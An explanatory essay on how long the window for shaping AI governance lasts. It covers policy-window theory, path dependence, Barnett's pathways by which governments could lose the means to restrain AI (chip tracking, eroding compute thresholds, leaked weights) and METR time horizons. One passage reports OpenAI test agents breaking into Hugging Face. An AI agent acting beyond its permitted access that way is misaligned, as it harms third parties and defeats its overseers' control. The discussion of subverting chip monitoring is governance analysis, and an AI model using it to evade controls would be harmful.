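# How Long the Window for Shaping AI Governance Is, and How Few People Work on It

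## The argument and the different meanings of "window"

AI governance is the set of laws, institutions, standards, agreements and company rules that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence, along with the work of designing those rules and winning support for them. For example, the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the large-scale risks of those models. The most capable general-purpose systems at a given time are called frontier AI. In 2026 they include the newest models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, which will no longer count as frontier AI once better ones appear.

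Some researchers, officials and company leaders believe that little time remains to influence how societies govern frontier AI, and that too few people work on its governance or on how it spreads through society. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what they mean by "governance", "spreading" and, above all, the "window" they say is closing.

People define AI governance work differently. The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* defines its field as "the study and shaping of local and global governance systems" that affect AI, and includes norms and processes as well as laws. By that definition, a law professor, a civil servant drafting a testing standard and a lobbyist trying to block a bill all work on AI governance. *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, an essay on how advocates could prepare for an AI-related crisis, puts the number of registered federal AI lobbyists in the United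 States at more than 3,500. So anyone who says that few people work on AI governance must mean a narrower group, usually people who work on severe risks or on behalf of the public, and nobody can check the claim until they specify the group.

Diffusion is the spread of AI into use across firms, governments and countries, as distinct from the invention of new capabilities. A language model may be good enough to draft a hospital's discharge letters years before any hospital lets it. Questions about diffusion include how fast adoption goes, who gains and loses from it, and what policy can do about either. The think tank IFP used the word in roughly this sense in a set of 23 policy ideas for a world in which AI systems do more and more of AI research. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) reports in his newsletter *Import AI 468* that one purpose of the set is to speed up "the diffusion of AI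 capabilities" by moving computing power and talent towards inference, which means running finished models for users.

Security analysts also use "diffusion" to mean the spread of chips or of model weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone with suitable hardware can copy and run. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued an export rule called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion to limit which countries could buy advanced chips and receive the weights of the strongest closed models. The Trump administration announced the rule's repeal that May. A country can possess this technology without using it much, for example if it fills a data centre with imported chips but its own firms hardly use AI. It can also use AI all day through a foreign company's website without having any such chips.

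### The argument in four premises

Written out in full, the case for moving people into this work goes as follows.

1. There is a period in which people can shape the governance of AI more cheaply or more effectively than they can later.
2. That period is short.
3. Few people work on AI governance and on diffusion questions.
4. Newcomers can become useful before the period ends, and they add more there than they would elsewhere.

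So talented people should move into governance and diffusion work.

Someone can accept any of these premises and deny the next. Premises 2 and 4 are also in tension. A shorter period strengthens the case for hurrying but leaves less time to learn the work, find a post and earn the trust of the officials who take advice. If the period lasts eighteen months and a newcomer needs two years to do this, the argument fails because the newcomer will be ready too late. Premise 3 also has a gap. A field can be small because nobody has noticed it, or because it offers few jobs in which one more person would change anything.

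The rest of the argument depends on Premise 1, which doesn't specify what is easier now than later. Writers use "window" to mean different periods, which start and end for different reasons. Some mean that politicians are paying attention now and may stop (an attention window). Others mean that the first rules are still unwritten (a rule-setting window), or that governments could still halt AI development (a control window).

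### Attention windows

An attention window is a period in which politicians are ready to act on an issue, and it can close and reopen. The idea goes back to the American political scientist John Kingdon, who in 1984 proposed a model of how problems reach the agenda of the US federal government. As Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain in *Multiple streams analysis*, Kingdon treated spotting a problem, working out the options and choosing one as separate streams of activity that can run in any order. He rejected the view that politicians first spot a problem, then officials work out the options, and then politicians pick the best one.

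The problem stream is the set of issues that compete for policymakers' attention. Policymakers can seriously consider only a few of the many issues they could take up, and which ones they consider depends less on how important an issue is than on how people frame it and what has just happened. A disaster can shift attention overnight, but even after a large one, that attention tends to fade unless the disaster confirms a worry people already had.

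The policy stream consists of possible solutions. Researchers, congressional staff, budget officials and interest-group analysts propose, criticise and trim them, often for years, until they seem technically workable, affordable and acceptable to the public and to elected politicians. Some of these solutions were first proposed for a different problem. The politics stream supplies the motive and opportunity to act. It includes the national mood, pressure from parties and interest groups, and changes of government or of the balance of power in Congress. In many cases, policy doesn't move without such a change.

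An attention window opens when the three streams meet. Somebody usually has to join them, a step that DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis call coupling in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*. Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. They put time, energy and money into a favoured solution and look for a problem to attach it to. The glossary entry *Policy Windows* recounts that he compared the opening to the launch window of a space flight. If the window is missed, the launch has to wait for the next alignment. Following Kingdon, Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows* lists what closes a window: the problem seems fixed, people conclude that the effort is going nowhere, the crisis passes, a key person leaves, or no single proposal emerges. Cairney and Zahariadis add that most windows close before anyone has used them.

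Attention jumps in days but solutions take years to develop, so a group that starts drafting when a crisis breaks is generally too late. According to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), one cost of poor agenda management is that windows close before workable solutions have enough evidence behind them. *The Pre-Positioning Problem* describes three American cases in which the drafting came first. The bank rescue of 2008 (TARP) passed within days, on terms that grew out of a three-page Treasury proposal from months earlier. Existing surveillance proposals became the core of the PATRIOT Act within weeks of September 11, 2001. The cyber incident reporting law of 2022 drew on a list of more than 80 recommendations that a commission had published nine months before the SolarWinds hack of 2020 came to light.

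These cases show that a ready draft can matter a great deal, but they are weaker evidence of how often it does, because Congress passed a law in all three. A proper test would include crises after which Congress passed nothing, and crises in which a finished draft lost to something improvised. The essay also concedes that the drafts in all three cases came through relationships inside government, which is discouraging for an outside advocate. The cases also differ in how long the window lasted. The rescue took days, while more than a year separated SolarWinds from the reporting law.

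In Kingdon's model, windows are brief, but the model gives no number of weeks or months, so it cannot settle that last point. The theory is loose in other respects too. DeLeo and colleagues found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited Kingdon's book or the standard chapters on his framework, but two coders found that only 334 of them applied it. Cairney (2017) complains in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* that most scholars who use the framework do so superficially.

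There is even less evidence for AI. Perry and Uuk (2019) called for a new subfield on how the policymaking process limits which AI policies are possible. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* later used Kingdon's framework to analyze 63 strategic AI documents that the US federal government had gathered between 2016 and 2020, and noted that few people had applied such frameworks to technology policy before. The framework helps make sense of what happened and identify what is missing, but it is of little use for predicting when Congress will act on AI.

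### Rule-setting windows

A rule-setting window is the early period when the first rules and institutions are easy to shape, before they become hard to change. The theory behind it is path dependence. In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, Pierson (2000) uses that term for processes in which each step along a path makes the next step in the same direction more likely, because switching to an alternative becomes harder. People often use the term more broadly, to mean only that history matters.

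He illustrates this with an urn that holds one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The first draw moves the share of red from one half to either two thirds or one third, a change of about 17 percentage points. When the urn holds a hundred balls, fifty of each colour, one more draw moves the share by about half a point. If the urn holds N balls and a share p of them is red, drawing a red one raises that share by (1 − p)/(N + 1), so a single draw changes the share less as the urn fills. The share settles at a level that nobody can predict at the start, and the early draws have the most influence on that level.

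Pierson thinks politics is especially prone to lock-in. Institutions are built to resist change, people acting collectively have reason to stay with what others are doing, and whoever holds power can use it to entrench an advantage. He also notes that the outcome that locks in may be worse than one available at the start, which enthusiasts for early action tend to overlook. An early rule sticks whether it is good or bad. This is half of the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that a technology is easiest to steer when people know least about its effects.

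Political scientists call the formative moments of such paths critical junctures. Capoccia and Kelemen, in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, define them as relatively short periods in which the choices of those involved are far more likely than usual to affect the outcome. "Relatively" here means short compared with the legacy the period leaves. A decade can be a critical juncture for an outcome a century later, but not for an outcome one year later. On this reading, premise 2 could be true of AI even if the first rules take ten years to write, provided that they last for fifty.

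Capoccia and Kelemen also insist that a juncture is always a juncture for some particular institution. A period that remakes a country's party system may leave its courts as they were, and in the same way the rules for testing frontier models could harden while those for liability remain fluid. Nor does a critical juncture have to end in change. If people seriously considered an alternative and then went back to the old arrangement, that was a juncture too, and scholars who study only the cases in which something changed will get a skewed picture. (The objection applies to the crisis laws above as well.)

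Politics played a large part in settling which side of the road Europeans drive on, whereas in the urn model and the economists' examples, lock-in comes from many small accidents, such as which side the first few drivers choose. Paris introduced an official keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests carried it to Belgium, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Germany, Poland and other countries. The rule spread because of the power of the state behind it. For AI, this suggests that adopting a rule first matters less than adopting it first in a place that others will follow or have to follow.

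### Control windows

A control window is the period in which governments still have the practical means to restrain AI development if they choose to. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) is about this kind of window and examines what could take those means away, including the spread of hardware and progress in algorithms. Whether governments should use those means is a separate question. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* favours trying hard to gain the ability to restrain development, but also raises the concern that restraint could concentrate power or give authoritarian regimes an advantage.

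### Three cases

An incident that makes headlines for a month adds to the problem stream, but an attention window opens only if someone also has a proposal ready and the politics allow it. In July 2026, for example, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, visited Congress afterwards and reporters asked whether Hugging Face had come up, the answer was "not really", according to notes by Diego Areas Munhoz reproduced in the newsletter *AI #179 Part 2*. According to the same notes, Altman was open to mandatory testing of models before release and favourable to federal independent auditing, but was not there to talk about specific bills.

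Corridor notes are thin evidence, and we cannot learn from them what committee staff were drafting that week. They do seem to fit Kingdon's description of streams that have not yet met, since several half-formed solutions were circulating and nobody was connecting one to the break-in. If Kingdon's kind of window did open that month, it closes when news coverage ends, and the next incident can reopen it. The rule-setting and control windows have barely changed. Unless a law has passed since then, the first rules are still unwritten, and governments have the same control over chips and data centres that they had in June.

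A first statute that later laws copy works differently. Suppose a legislature requires anyone who trains a model with more than a set amount of computing power to publish a safety plan. Companies hire people to write the plans, and their lawyers get used to the threshold. A second legislature, which lacks expertise, borrows the definition because the companies already comply with it and will not oppose it. A third legislature then has two laws to copy. Each copy makes it harder to define frontier AI in another way, so the rule-setting window for that definition gradually closes. The window stays open for issues the statute left out, such as who pays when a model causes harm.

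This kind of window can reopen. Pierson quotes the political scientist Margaret Levi as saying that there will be other choice points, but that entrenched arrangements get in the way of an easy reversal. Sweden, for example, spent four years preparing to move its traffic from the left side of the road to the right in 1967. Passing the statute also affects the other windows. It may well close the attention window, since Commons Library says such windows can close when a problem seems fixed, and advocates who wanted a stronger law may wait years for another try. It could have the opposite effect on the control window if the law gives officials information or powers that they lacked.

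In the last case, a developer publicly releases the weights of a model that could help a small group carry out a catastrophic attack. Within hours, people in many countries have copies. The developer can delete its own copy and courts can order others to do the same, but no government can find every copy. For this model, the control window has closed permanently. Barnett counts the release of catastrophically dangerous models among the pathways by which governments could lose control. But training a more capable successor still takes a great many chips, so governments that can see and restrict those chips can still restrain the development of later models.

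The release would also make headlines, so an attention window would probably open on the same day the control window for that model closed. Politicians would be most willing to act on the model just after they lost the ability to recall it. If no law on publishing weights existed, they might then write one in a hurry, and later governments would inherit whatever it contained.

### Arguing from one window to another

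People who say "the window is closing" often mean one of these periods but rely on evidence about another. *New Global Governance Window*, an essay on how the Global South could gain influence over AI, cites Kingdon's model and describes a "unique window of opportunity" to secure seats in institutions that are now taking shape. But Kingdon's windows recur, so his model gives no reason to think that a country that misses this one has missed its chance. If there is a reason, it is path dependence, because founding members write procedures that latecomers find hard to change. That may be true, but supporting it requires evidence about how international bodies treat late arrivals, and a theory of agenda setting does not contain that evidence.

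*The Pre-Positioning Problem* also shifts between meanings of "window". It first warns that AI may go from seeming fairly limited to being capable of large-scale harm in years rather than decades, so the window for managing the transition may be short. It then turns to Kingdon's policy windows, which are short for different reasons. Faster AI progress does not shorten the time legislators spend on an issue, and it might well lead to more attention windows by producing more incidents.

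The two claims can be joined, and the essay comes close to doing so when it refers to a "handful" of policy windows over the next few years. If governments will lose the means to restrain AI by some date, only a limited number of attention windows will open before then, and each one missed is a larger fraction of those that remain. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on the date, so anyone who makes it needs to explain how the control window closes as well as how Congress acts.

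What a newcomer should do also depends on which window is meant. Someone who spends three years learning to draft legislation may miss two attention windows but be ready for the third. If the rule-setting window for a particular statute is closing, the same person will find the definitions already fixed and will have to work on amendments, or in a country that has not legislated yet. If the control window closes in two years, the training will come too late to serve its purpose.

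## How governments could lose the means to restrain AI

Nobody has put a reliable date on when governments could lose the means to restrain AI, but Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) lists developments that could cause that loss. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett supposes that major governments come to see further frontier development as an unacceptable risk, and asks whether they could still stop it.

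He leaves open whether they should come to see it that way, but his employer, MIRI, has a firmer view. According to its *Summary* (2026) of an earlier paper on AI governance, humanity can avoid an unacceptable risk of catastrophe only by building an "off switch" for AI development and then, most likely, using it.

### The regime and fifteen ways to lose it

Barnett assumes that states would restrain AI in the way that *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes, a paper he co-wrote with Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. States would ban any training run that uses more than a set amount of computing power (compute). To enforce the ban, they would gather every cluster of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centres and track newly made chips to make sure they go nowhere else. They would also restrict research that would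 make the ban useless, such as work on getting more general capability out of less compute, and let other states verify their compliance with all these measures. People could go on using existing models.

The ban targets training because training is much easier to detect than use is. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, the processors that do most AI computation, but a handful can run the finished model. So the plan works only if nobody trains a "catastrophically dangerous" model. Barnett's definition of that phrase covers models that could cause catastrophic harm themselves, models that could substantially help to build such a model, and models that someone could modify to do either. A system that was harmless to the public but very good at AI research would count, so governments might have to act earlier than the phrase suggests.

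Barnett then describes fifteen pathways by which governments could lose these means, and rates how easily they could undo each.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Subversion of chip monitoring | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | |
| Training threshold | | Distributed training; failure of research restrictions | Continued algorithmic progress; new paradigms and inference scaling |
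| Dangerous models | | | Creation of a dangerous model; its release; release of autonomous models |
| Politics | AI company influence; states refusing verification; weak deterrence and enforcement | Societal dependence and public support; geopolitical changes | |

The ratings are Barnett's own judgements, and he attaches no probabilities or dates to them. The four pathways he rates "reversible" are less reassuring than that rating suggests. He also maps how the pathways lead to one another, and eight of the other fourteen can directly cause the creation of a dangerous model. Two of those eight, subversion of monitoring and refusal of verification, are rated reversible. A state that turns inspectors away can let them in two years later, but that won't undo the creation of a dangerous model if someone trained one in the meantime.

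### Chips

Barnett thinks governments could track new chips fairly easily. A few factories make nearly all high-end AI chips, a few suppliers provide the memory and the lithography machines, and new ways of making semiconductors have taken decades to mature.

Chips that have already been sold are harder to track. Smuggled chips leave no formal records. Barnett cites a March 2026 CNN report that a technology company's co-founder faced charges of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. Chips also spread legally. He cites a May 2026 Reuters report that the United States had cleared sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to ten Chinese firms. Governments may make tracking harder by stockpiling chips in anticipation of a ban or by keeping inspectors out of military data centres. Even a state that honestly accounts for all its chips still has to convince its rivals that it has done so.

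A few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power, which makes it easier for governments to keep track of chips. But the number of untracked chips matters more than their share. If governments can account for 98 per cent of all AI chips, 20,000 are untracked when the world has a million chips, and 200,000 when it has ten million. The larger number is more than a frontier training run needs today. The untracked chips would probably sit in many small clusters, so they become more dangerous as developers get better at distributed training, which spreads one training run over many sites. Frontier companies and smaller groups both publish research on this.

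Someone might also find a way to subvert the monitoring of chips inside the approved data centres, and states could stop trusting the monitoring even if they only suspected this had happened.

### How fast a threshold wears out

Algorithmic progress means that developers need less compute each year to reach the same level of capability. This undermines a training compute threshold because developers may become able to train a dangerous model while staying below it, or to train one on a cluster too small for anyone to monitor.

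Suppose a dangerous capability today requires 1,000 times as much compute as the threshold permits. If the requirement shrinks by a factor of *r* each year, it reaches the threshold after log(1,000)/log(*r*) years. That is about 6.3 years at 3× a year, 3 years at 10×, and 1.7 years at 60×. Barnett cites estimates ranging from 3× to 60×. Governments can lower the threshold, but each time they would have to find and monitor smaller clusters. A compute threshold probably wouldn't work at all if one consumer GPU were enough to develop the capability.

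The low figure comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, who studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and looked only at pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The high figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Its author picked out the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached each capability level with the least compute so far, then fitted a line for each level to estimate how fast the compute requirement fell. The median slope was 16× a year, and a subjectively weighted average was 60×. The author expected only about 20× for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2× to 200×. In the example, that interval corresponds to a range from ten years down to 1.3 years.

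Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, is no more certain. Its post *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10× a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2× to 50×. Epoch AI acknowledges that the data are poor. Companies rarely disclose their training compute, benchmarks go out of date quickly, and some of the trend lines are fitted to so few models that one gives a rate of 30,000× a year.

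Using any single rate is also a problem because efficiency gains seem to depend on scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed known improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed. With estimates from other papers added, they could explain a gain of less than 100-fold at small scales. Most of the rest seems to come from two changes whose benefits grow with scale, chiefly the switch from an older type of neural network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A hundredfold gain in eleven years is about 1.5× a year, and at that rate the threshold in the example would last more than sixteen years.

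That would help Barnett's regime, but I wouldn't rely on it. The experiments used models far below any threshold under discussion, and Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate across several orders of magnitude.

The experiments also left out better training data, which Epoch AI's post suggests may be the source of most of the gains. A small developer can get some of that benefit cheaply by training on a stronger model's outputs.

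Averages also understate the efficiency of the best developers, whom a government would worry about most. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, 2026) found that among smaller models, some developers got up to 61 times as much out of their compute as others. If efficiency improves 10× a year, a 61-fold advantage equals about 1.8 years of progress. A threshold that would restrain a typical developer for three years might restrain the best for little more than one.

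This is why Barnett's regime restricts research as well as training. He thinks governments would need such restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months. If the restrictions slowed progress from 10× a year to 3×, the threshold in the example would last 3.3 years longer. The ban on large training runs might itself slow algorithmic progress somewhat, since a literature review that its lead researcher describes in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that the largest algorithmic advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. But in the analysis in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), only very tight caps on compute slowed algorithmic progress dramatically. Even where no ban is planned, lawmakers may have to update thresholds very frequently, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns.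 The report also advises against using training compute alone.

### After someone trains a dangerous model

Once a dangerous model exists, deleting it doesn't solve the problem, because its developer can't prove to other states that every copy is gone. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and training leaves copies on many chips. Governments would have to watch the developer indefinitely and start monitoring inference, which the regime was meant to make unnecessary. If the weights then became public, Barnett thinks they would very likely run on clusters too small to monitor.

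Several companies deliberately release the weights of their best models, so the lag between the best closed models and the best open ones gives a rough idea of how soon a new capability becomes available to everyone. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its general index of capability. For cyber capabilities alone, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months.

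Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open and closed models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. GLM-5.2, an open model from the company Z.ai, matched closed models that were four months older on short hacking tasks. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it matched one that was almost seven months older. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. AISI cautions that open models may not repeat the unusually large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. This is compatible with AISI's findings, since a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in capability when models improve quickly.

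The lag of four to seven months suggests how long a dangerous capability would stay in a few hands if governments did nothing. The times in the 1,000-fold example are all far longer, but they measure how long a threshold would hold once it was in force. A training ban would also bind the companies behind the best open models, because they train on large clusters too. At present, governments do little about open release. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the White House's voluntary framework covers cyber-risk reviews of certain closed models but reportedly leaves out open ones.

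### Dependence on AI

Governments could also keep every technical means of restraining AI but find that using them has become too disruptive or unpopular. As firms, armies and households build AI into what they do, restraining it causes more disruption, and that disruption becomes easier to see. Investors are already paying for data centres on the assumption that capabilities will keep improving. People may also come to support AI development because it helps with medical research or dangerous work, or because they have grown attached to an AI companion. Barnett rates this pathway as difficult to reverse, though he notes that job losses or misuse could turn the public against AI development.

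How much this matters depends on timing. Under the regime, a hospital that uses AI to draft its letters could keep its current model and would lose only later improvements. Voters might accept that, since it is a smaller sacrifice than giving up AI. But if the model in daily use were catastrophically dangerous, governments would have to restrict something people already relied on.

### Why small developers may catch up

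*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) raises a similar concern with a different argument. It compares a frontier developer, whose spending on training grows about 3.6-fold each year, with a "meek" developer who spends $1,000 every time. Both benefit from cheaper hardware (1.4× a year) and better algorithms (2.8× a year), so the meek developer's effective compute grows about 3.9-fold a year and the frontier developer's 14-fold.

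The frontier developer's lead in compute grows forever, but its lead in performance doesn't. The reason is diminishing returns. The paper measures performance by loss, which is how badly a model predicts text, and uses the formula

L(C) = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

where C is effective compute and 1.7 is a floor that no amount of compute gets below. Each doubling of compute removes about a tenth of whatever loss remains above the floor. The frontier developer soon has little left to remove, and the meek developer keeps gaining.

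With these numbers, the gap peaks about 3.3 years after the two start level, at 24 per cent of their initial loss above the floor. After ten years it has fallen to 10 per cent, although the frontier developer by then spends about $340 million on a training run and the other still spends $1,000. After twenty years it is under 2 per cent.

The paper calls the years around the peak a "governance window". While a few large organisations are far ahead, governments can aim rules at them, and trusted developers can learn to handle powerful models before everyone has them. The paper also warns that a small group can use the same years to accumulate power.

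The result depends heavily on the measure. A follow-up paper, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), proves that the gap always closes on a measure with a ceiling, such as the percentage of test questions a model gets right. On a measure without a ceiling, the gap closes (under mild conditions) only if performance grows more slowly than log log C, which grows so slowly that squaring the compute adds only a constant. The length of task that a model can complete grows much faster than that, so the frontier stays ahead on this measure. Both outcomes can hold at the same time. In chess, the strongest engines may keep improving with more compute, but any cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion.

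Some dangerous capabilities resemble beating the world champion, in that a model only has to reach a fixed level of skill. If most of the harm becomes possible once a model can reliably guide a novice through a dangerous task, it matters little that frontier models are better still. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that limiting a rival's compute only delays the rival in reaching such capabilities.

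The timing is less certain than the direction. *Meek Models* assumes that both developers get the same 2.8× gain from better algorithms, but the experiments on scale described above suggest that small developers gain less. At 2.8×, a fixed budget buys 1,000 times as much effective compute after about five years, while at 1.5× this takes more than nine years. In the paper's own data, the performance of commercial models at a fixed price per token has converged on the best available, but a comparison by model size was inconclusive. Gundlach and colleagues also doubt that their model holds for systems that learn from their own synthetic data or compete against one another.

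Both arguments depend on algorithmic progress, but the window closes differently in each. In Barnett's argument, it closes when someone can build a dangerous model without governments noticing, however far ahead the leaders are. This can happen in a day if somebody publishes the weights of such a model. In *Meek Models*, diminishing returns close the window gradually, even if nobody smuggles a chip or leaks a model. Cheaper hardware also matters more in *Meek Models*, because a fixed budget buys more computation each year, whereas Barnett's threshold is an amount of computation.

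The two accounts can lead to opposite advice. *Meek Models* raises the possibility that a safety-minded organisation could invest heavily, get further ahead and use the extra time for safety research. On Barnett's account, that organisation might close the window itself by training the first catastrophically dangerous model.

### What Barnett recommends

Barnett recommends several measures, none of which would halt AI development now. He wants governments to find out where existing chips are, enforce export controls against smuggling, and require new chips to carry tamper-resistant mechanisms that report their location. Small buyers would mostly rent computing power from large cloud providers rather than own chips. Governments would also keep chip manufacturing concentrated by limiting where chipmaking equipment goes, and fund research on ways to monitor whether chips are being used for training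 or inference.

Governments would also need to know what companies are building. At a minimum, Barnett wants mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and chip stockpiles, along with protection for whistleblowers. He also suggests outside audits and resident inspectors like those the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses. Abroad, he prioritises talks between the United States and China, which could begin with an exchange of information about where large data centres are.

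He describes the drawbacks as relatively small. That seems fair for incident reports but less so for the limits on chip sales, which would make universities and small firms more dependent on a few cloud companies. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* also warns of "overhangs", in which progress builds up behind a restriction and then arrives all at once. If algorithms improved tenfold a year during a three-year ban, whoever trained the first large model afterwards would get a thousandfold efficiency gain in one step.

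### How far the argument reaches

Much of AI governance doesn't require the ability to stop training. A court can make a company pay for harm without knowing where every chip is, and a regulator can demand safety reports from the handful of companies known to be at the frontier. Barnett concedes that comprehensive monitoring may not be directly relevant to rules of this kind, so people who plan to work on liability or disclosure can't use his paper to estimate how long they have.

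He replies that such rules give less assurance, and that governments that wanted to slow or steer AI, rather than halt it, would need largely the same monitoring. *Meek Models* suggests a further limit. Reporting rules work well while a few large companies build all the most capable models, but would miss much more if thousands of small developers could build comparable ones. Nobody can sue an anonymous developer either. These forms of governance may outlast the control window, but would cover less of what matters.

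Because the AI industry is concentrated, governments have more time than the word "closing" implies. Mertens attributes 80 to 90 per cent of performance differences at the frontier to training compute, so a developer without a very large cluster probably can't lead. Such clusters and the factories that supply them are hard to hide. As long as that remains true, governments that cooperate can probably restrain frontier development. Keeping a particular capability out of reach is harder, because the compute it requires keeps falling even after frontier development stops. Governments could therefore keep control of the most advanced systems long after they lose control of the first dangerous one.

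A more awkward problem is that nobody can say when the point of no return will come. Before Barnett's paper, *The date of AI Takeover* argued that the date that matters is the day people lose the ability to reduce the risk much, which could come years before any obvious milestone. Barnett accepts that nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, and that nobody knows what a model will be able to do until someone trains it. He concludes that governments should act early, which is an argument for precaution and needs its own defence. The same uncertainty makes it hard to estimate how long the window is. Barnett gives good reasons to think that it can close, but they would have been much the same five years ago, and they don't help a student judge whether three years of training is too long.

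Governments can measure some of the trends that weaken their ability to restrain AI, including the number of chips outside known data centres, the compute needed to match last year's models, and how far open models lag behind the most advanced ones. No one knows at what level any of these becomes dangerous, but governments can track whether they are getting worse. They could also change abruptly if AI systems took over much of AI research, because limits on human researchers would then achieve far less.

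## How fast AI capability is growing and how much time forecasts leave

The most widely used measure of how close AI systems are to doing AI research themselves comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than the model's working time. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would.

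### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of its tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. An AI agent then tries every task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which we can write as

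p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the task's length in human time, p is the agent's chance of success, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and k describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

METR puts the 50 per cent horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, puts its 80 per cent horizon at about four hours. If we take 16 hours as exact, those two values give k = 1. On that curve, the model would already complete about 9 per cent of tasks that take a person a month, though METR has no good way to check the curve for tasks that long.

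A 50 per cent horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, so a model's chance of completing any particular one may be far from 50 per cent. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour in early 2025, GPT-5 about three and a half hours that August, and Claude Opus 4.6 about twelve hours in February 2026. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake, which cut recent values by up to 20 per cent. When it added Mythos Preview in May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

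### Three doubling times

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that its growth may have sped up in 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks. On the new estimates, the horizon doubled every 131 days (a little over four months) from 2023 onwards, and every 89 days from 2024 onwards. The three rates correspond to growth of about 3×, 7× and 17× a year. They differ mainly because they are measured from different starting years.

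A working month is about 167 hours, assuming a 2,000-hour working year. Getting there from 16 hours takes about 3.4 doublings (log₂(167/16)), and getting there from the 80 per cent horizon of four hours takes about 5.4.

| Doubling time | To a month at 50% success | To a month at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | 16 months |
| 4 months | 14 months | 22 months |
| 7 months | 24 months | 38 months |

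If we count from May 2026, the middle column runs from March 2027 to spring 2028. Requiring an 80% success rate instead of 50% adds six to fourteen months.

Current time horizons are less certain than how fast they double. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis, allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the completion times as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A shift of that size equals 1.2 doublings, or about five months at a doubling time of four months.

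A tenfold increase in task length may also be a bigger jump in difficulty at some points on the scale than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how difficulty for an AI rises with the time a task takes a human. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Frontier models crossed most of that easy stretch between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so trend lines that include those years may overestimate future growth. However, the easy stretch can't explain the growth since Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

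### What the tasks leave out

METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can mark the results. The people it times have little background on each task, like new hires, so an employee who knows the project might finish far sooner. METR has found that agents do worse on messier work, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. People often overlook these caveats. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people sharing the chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers.

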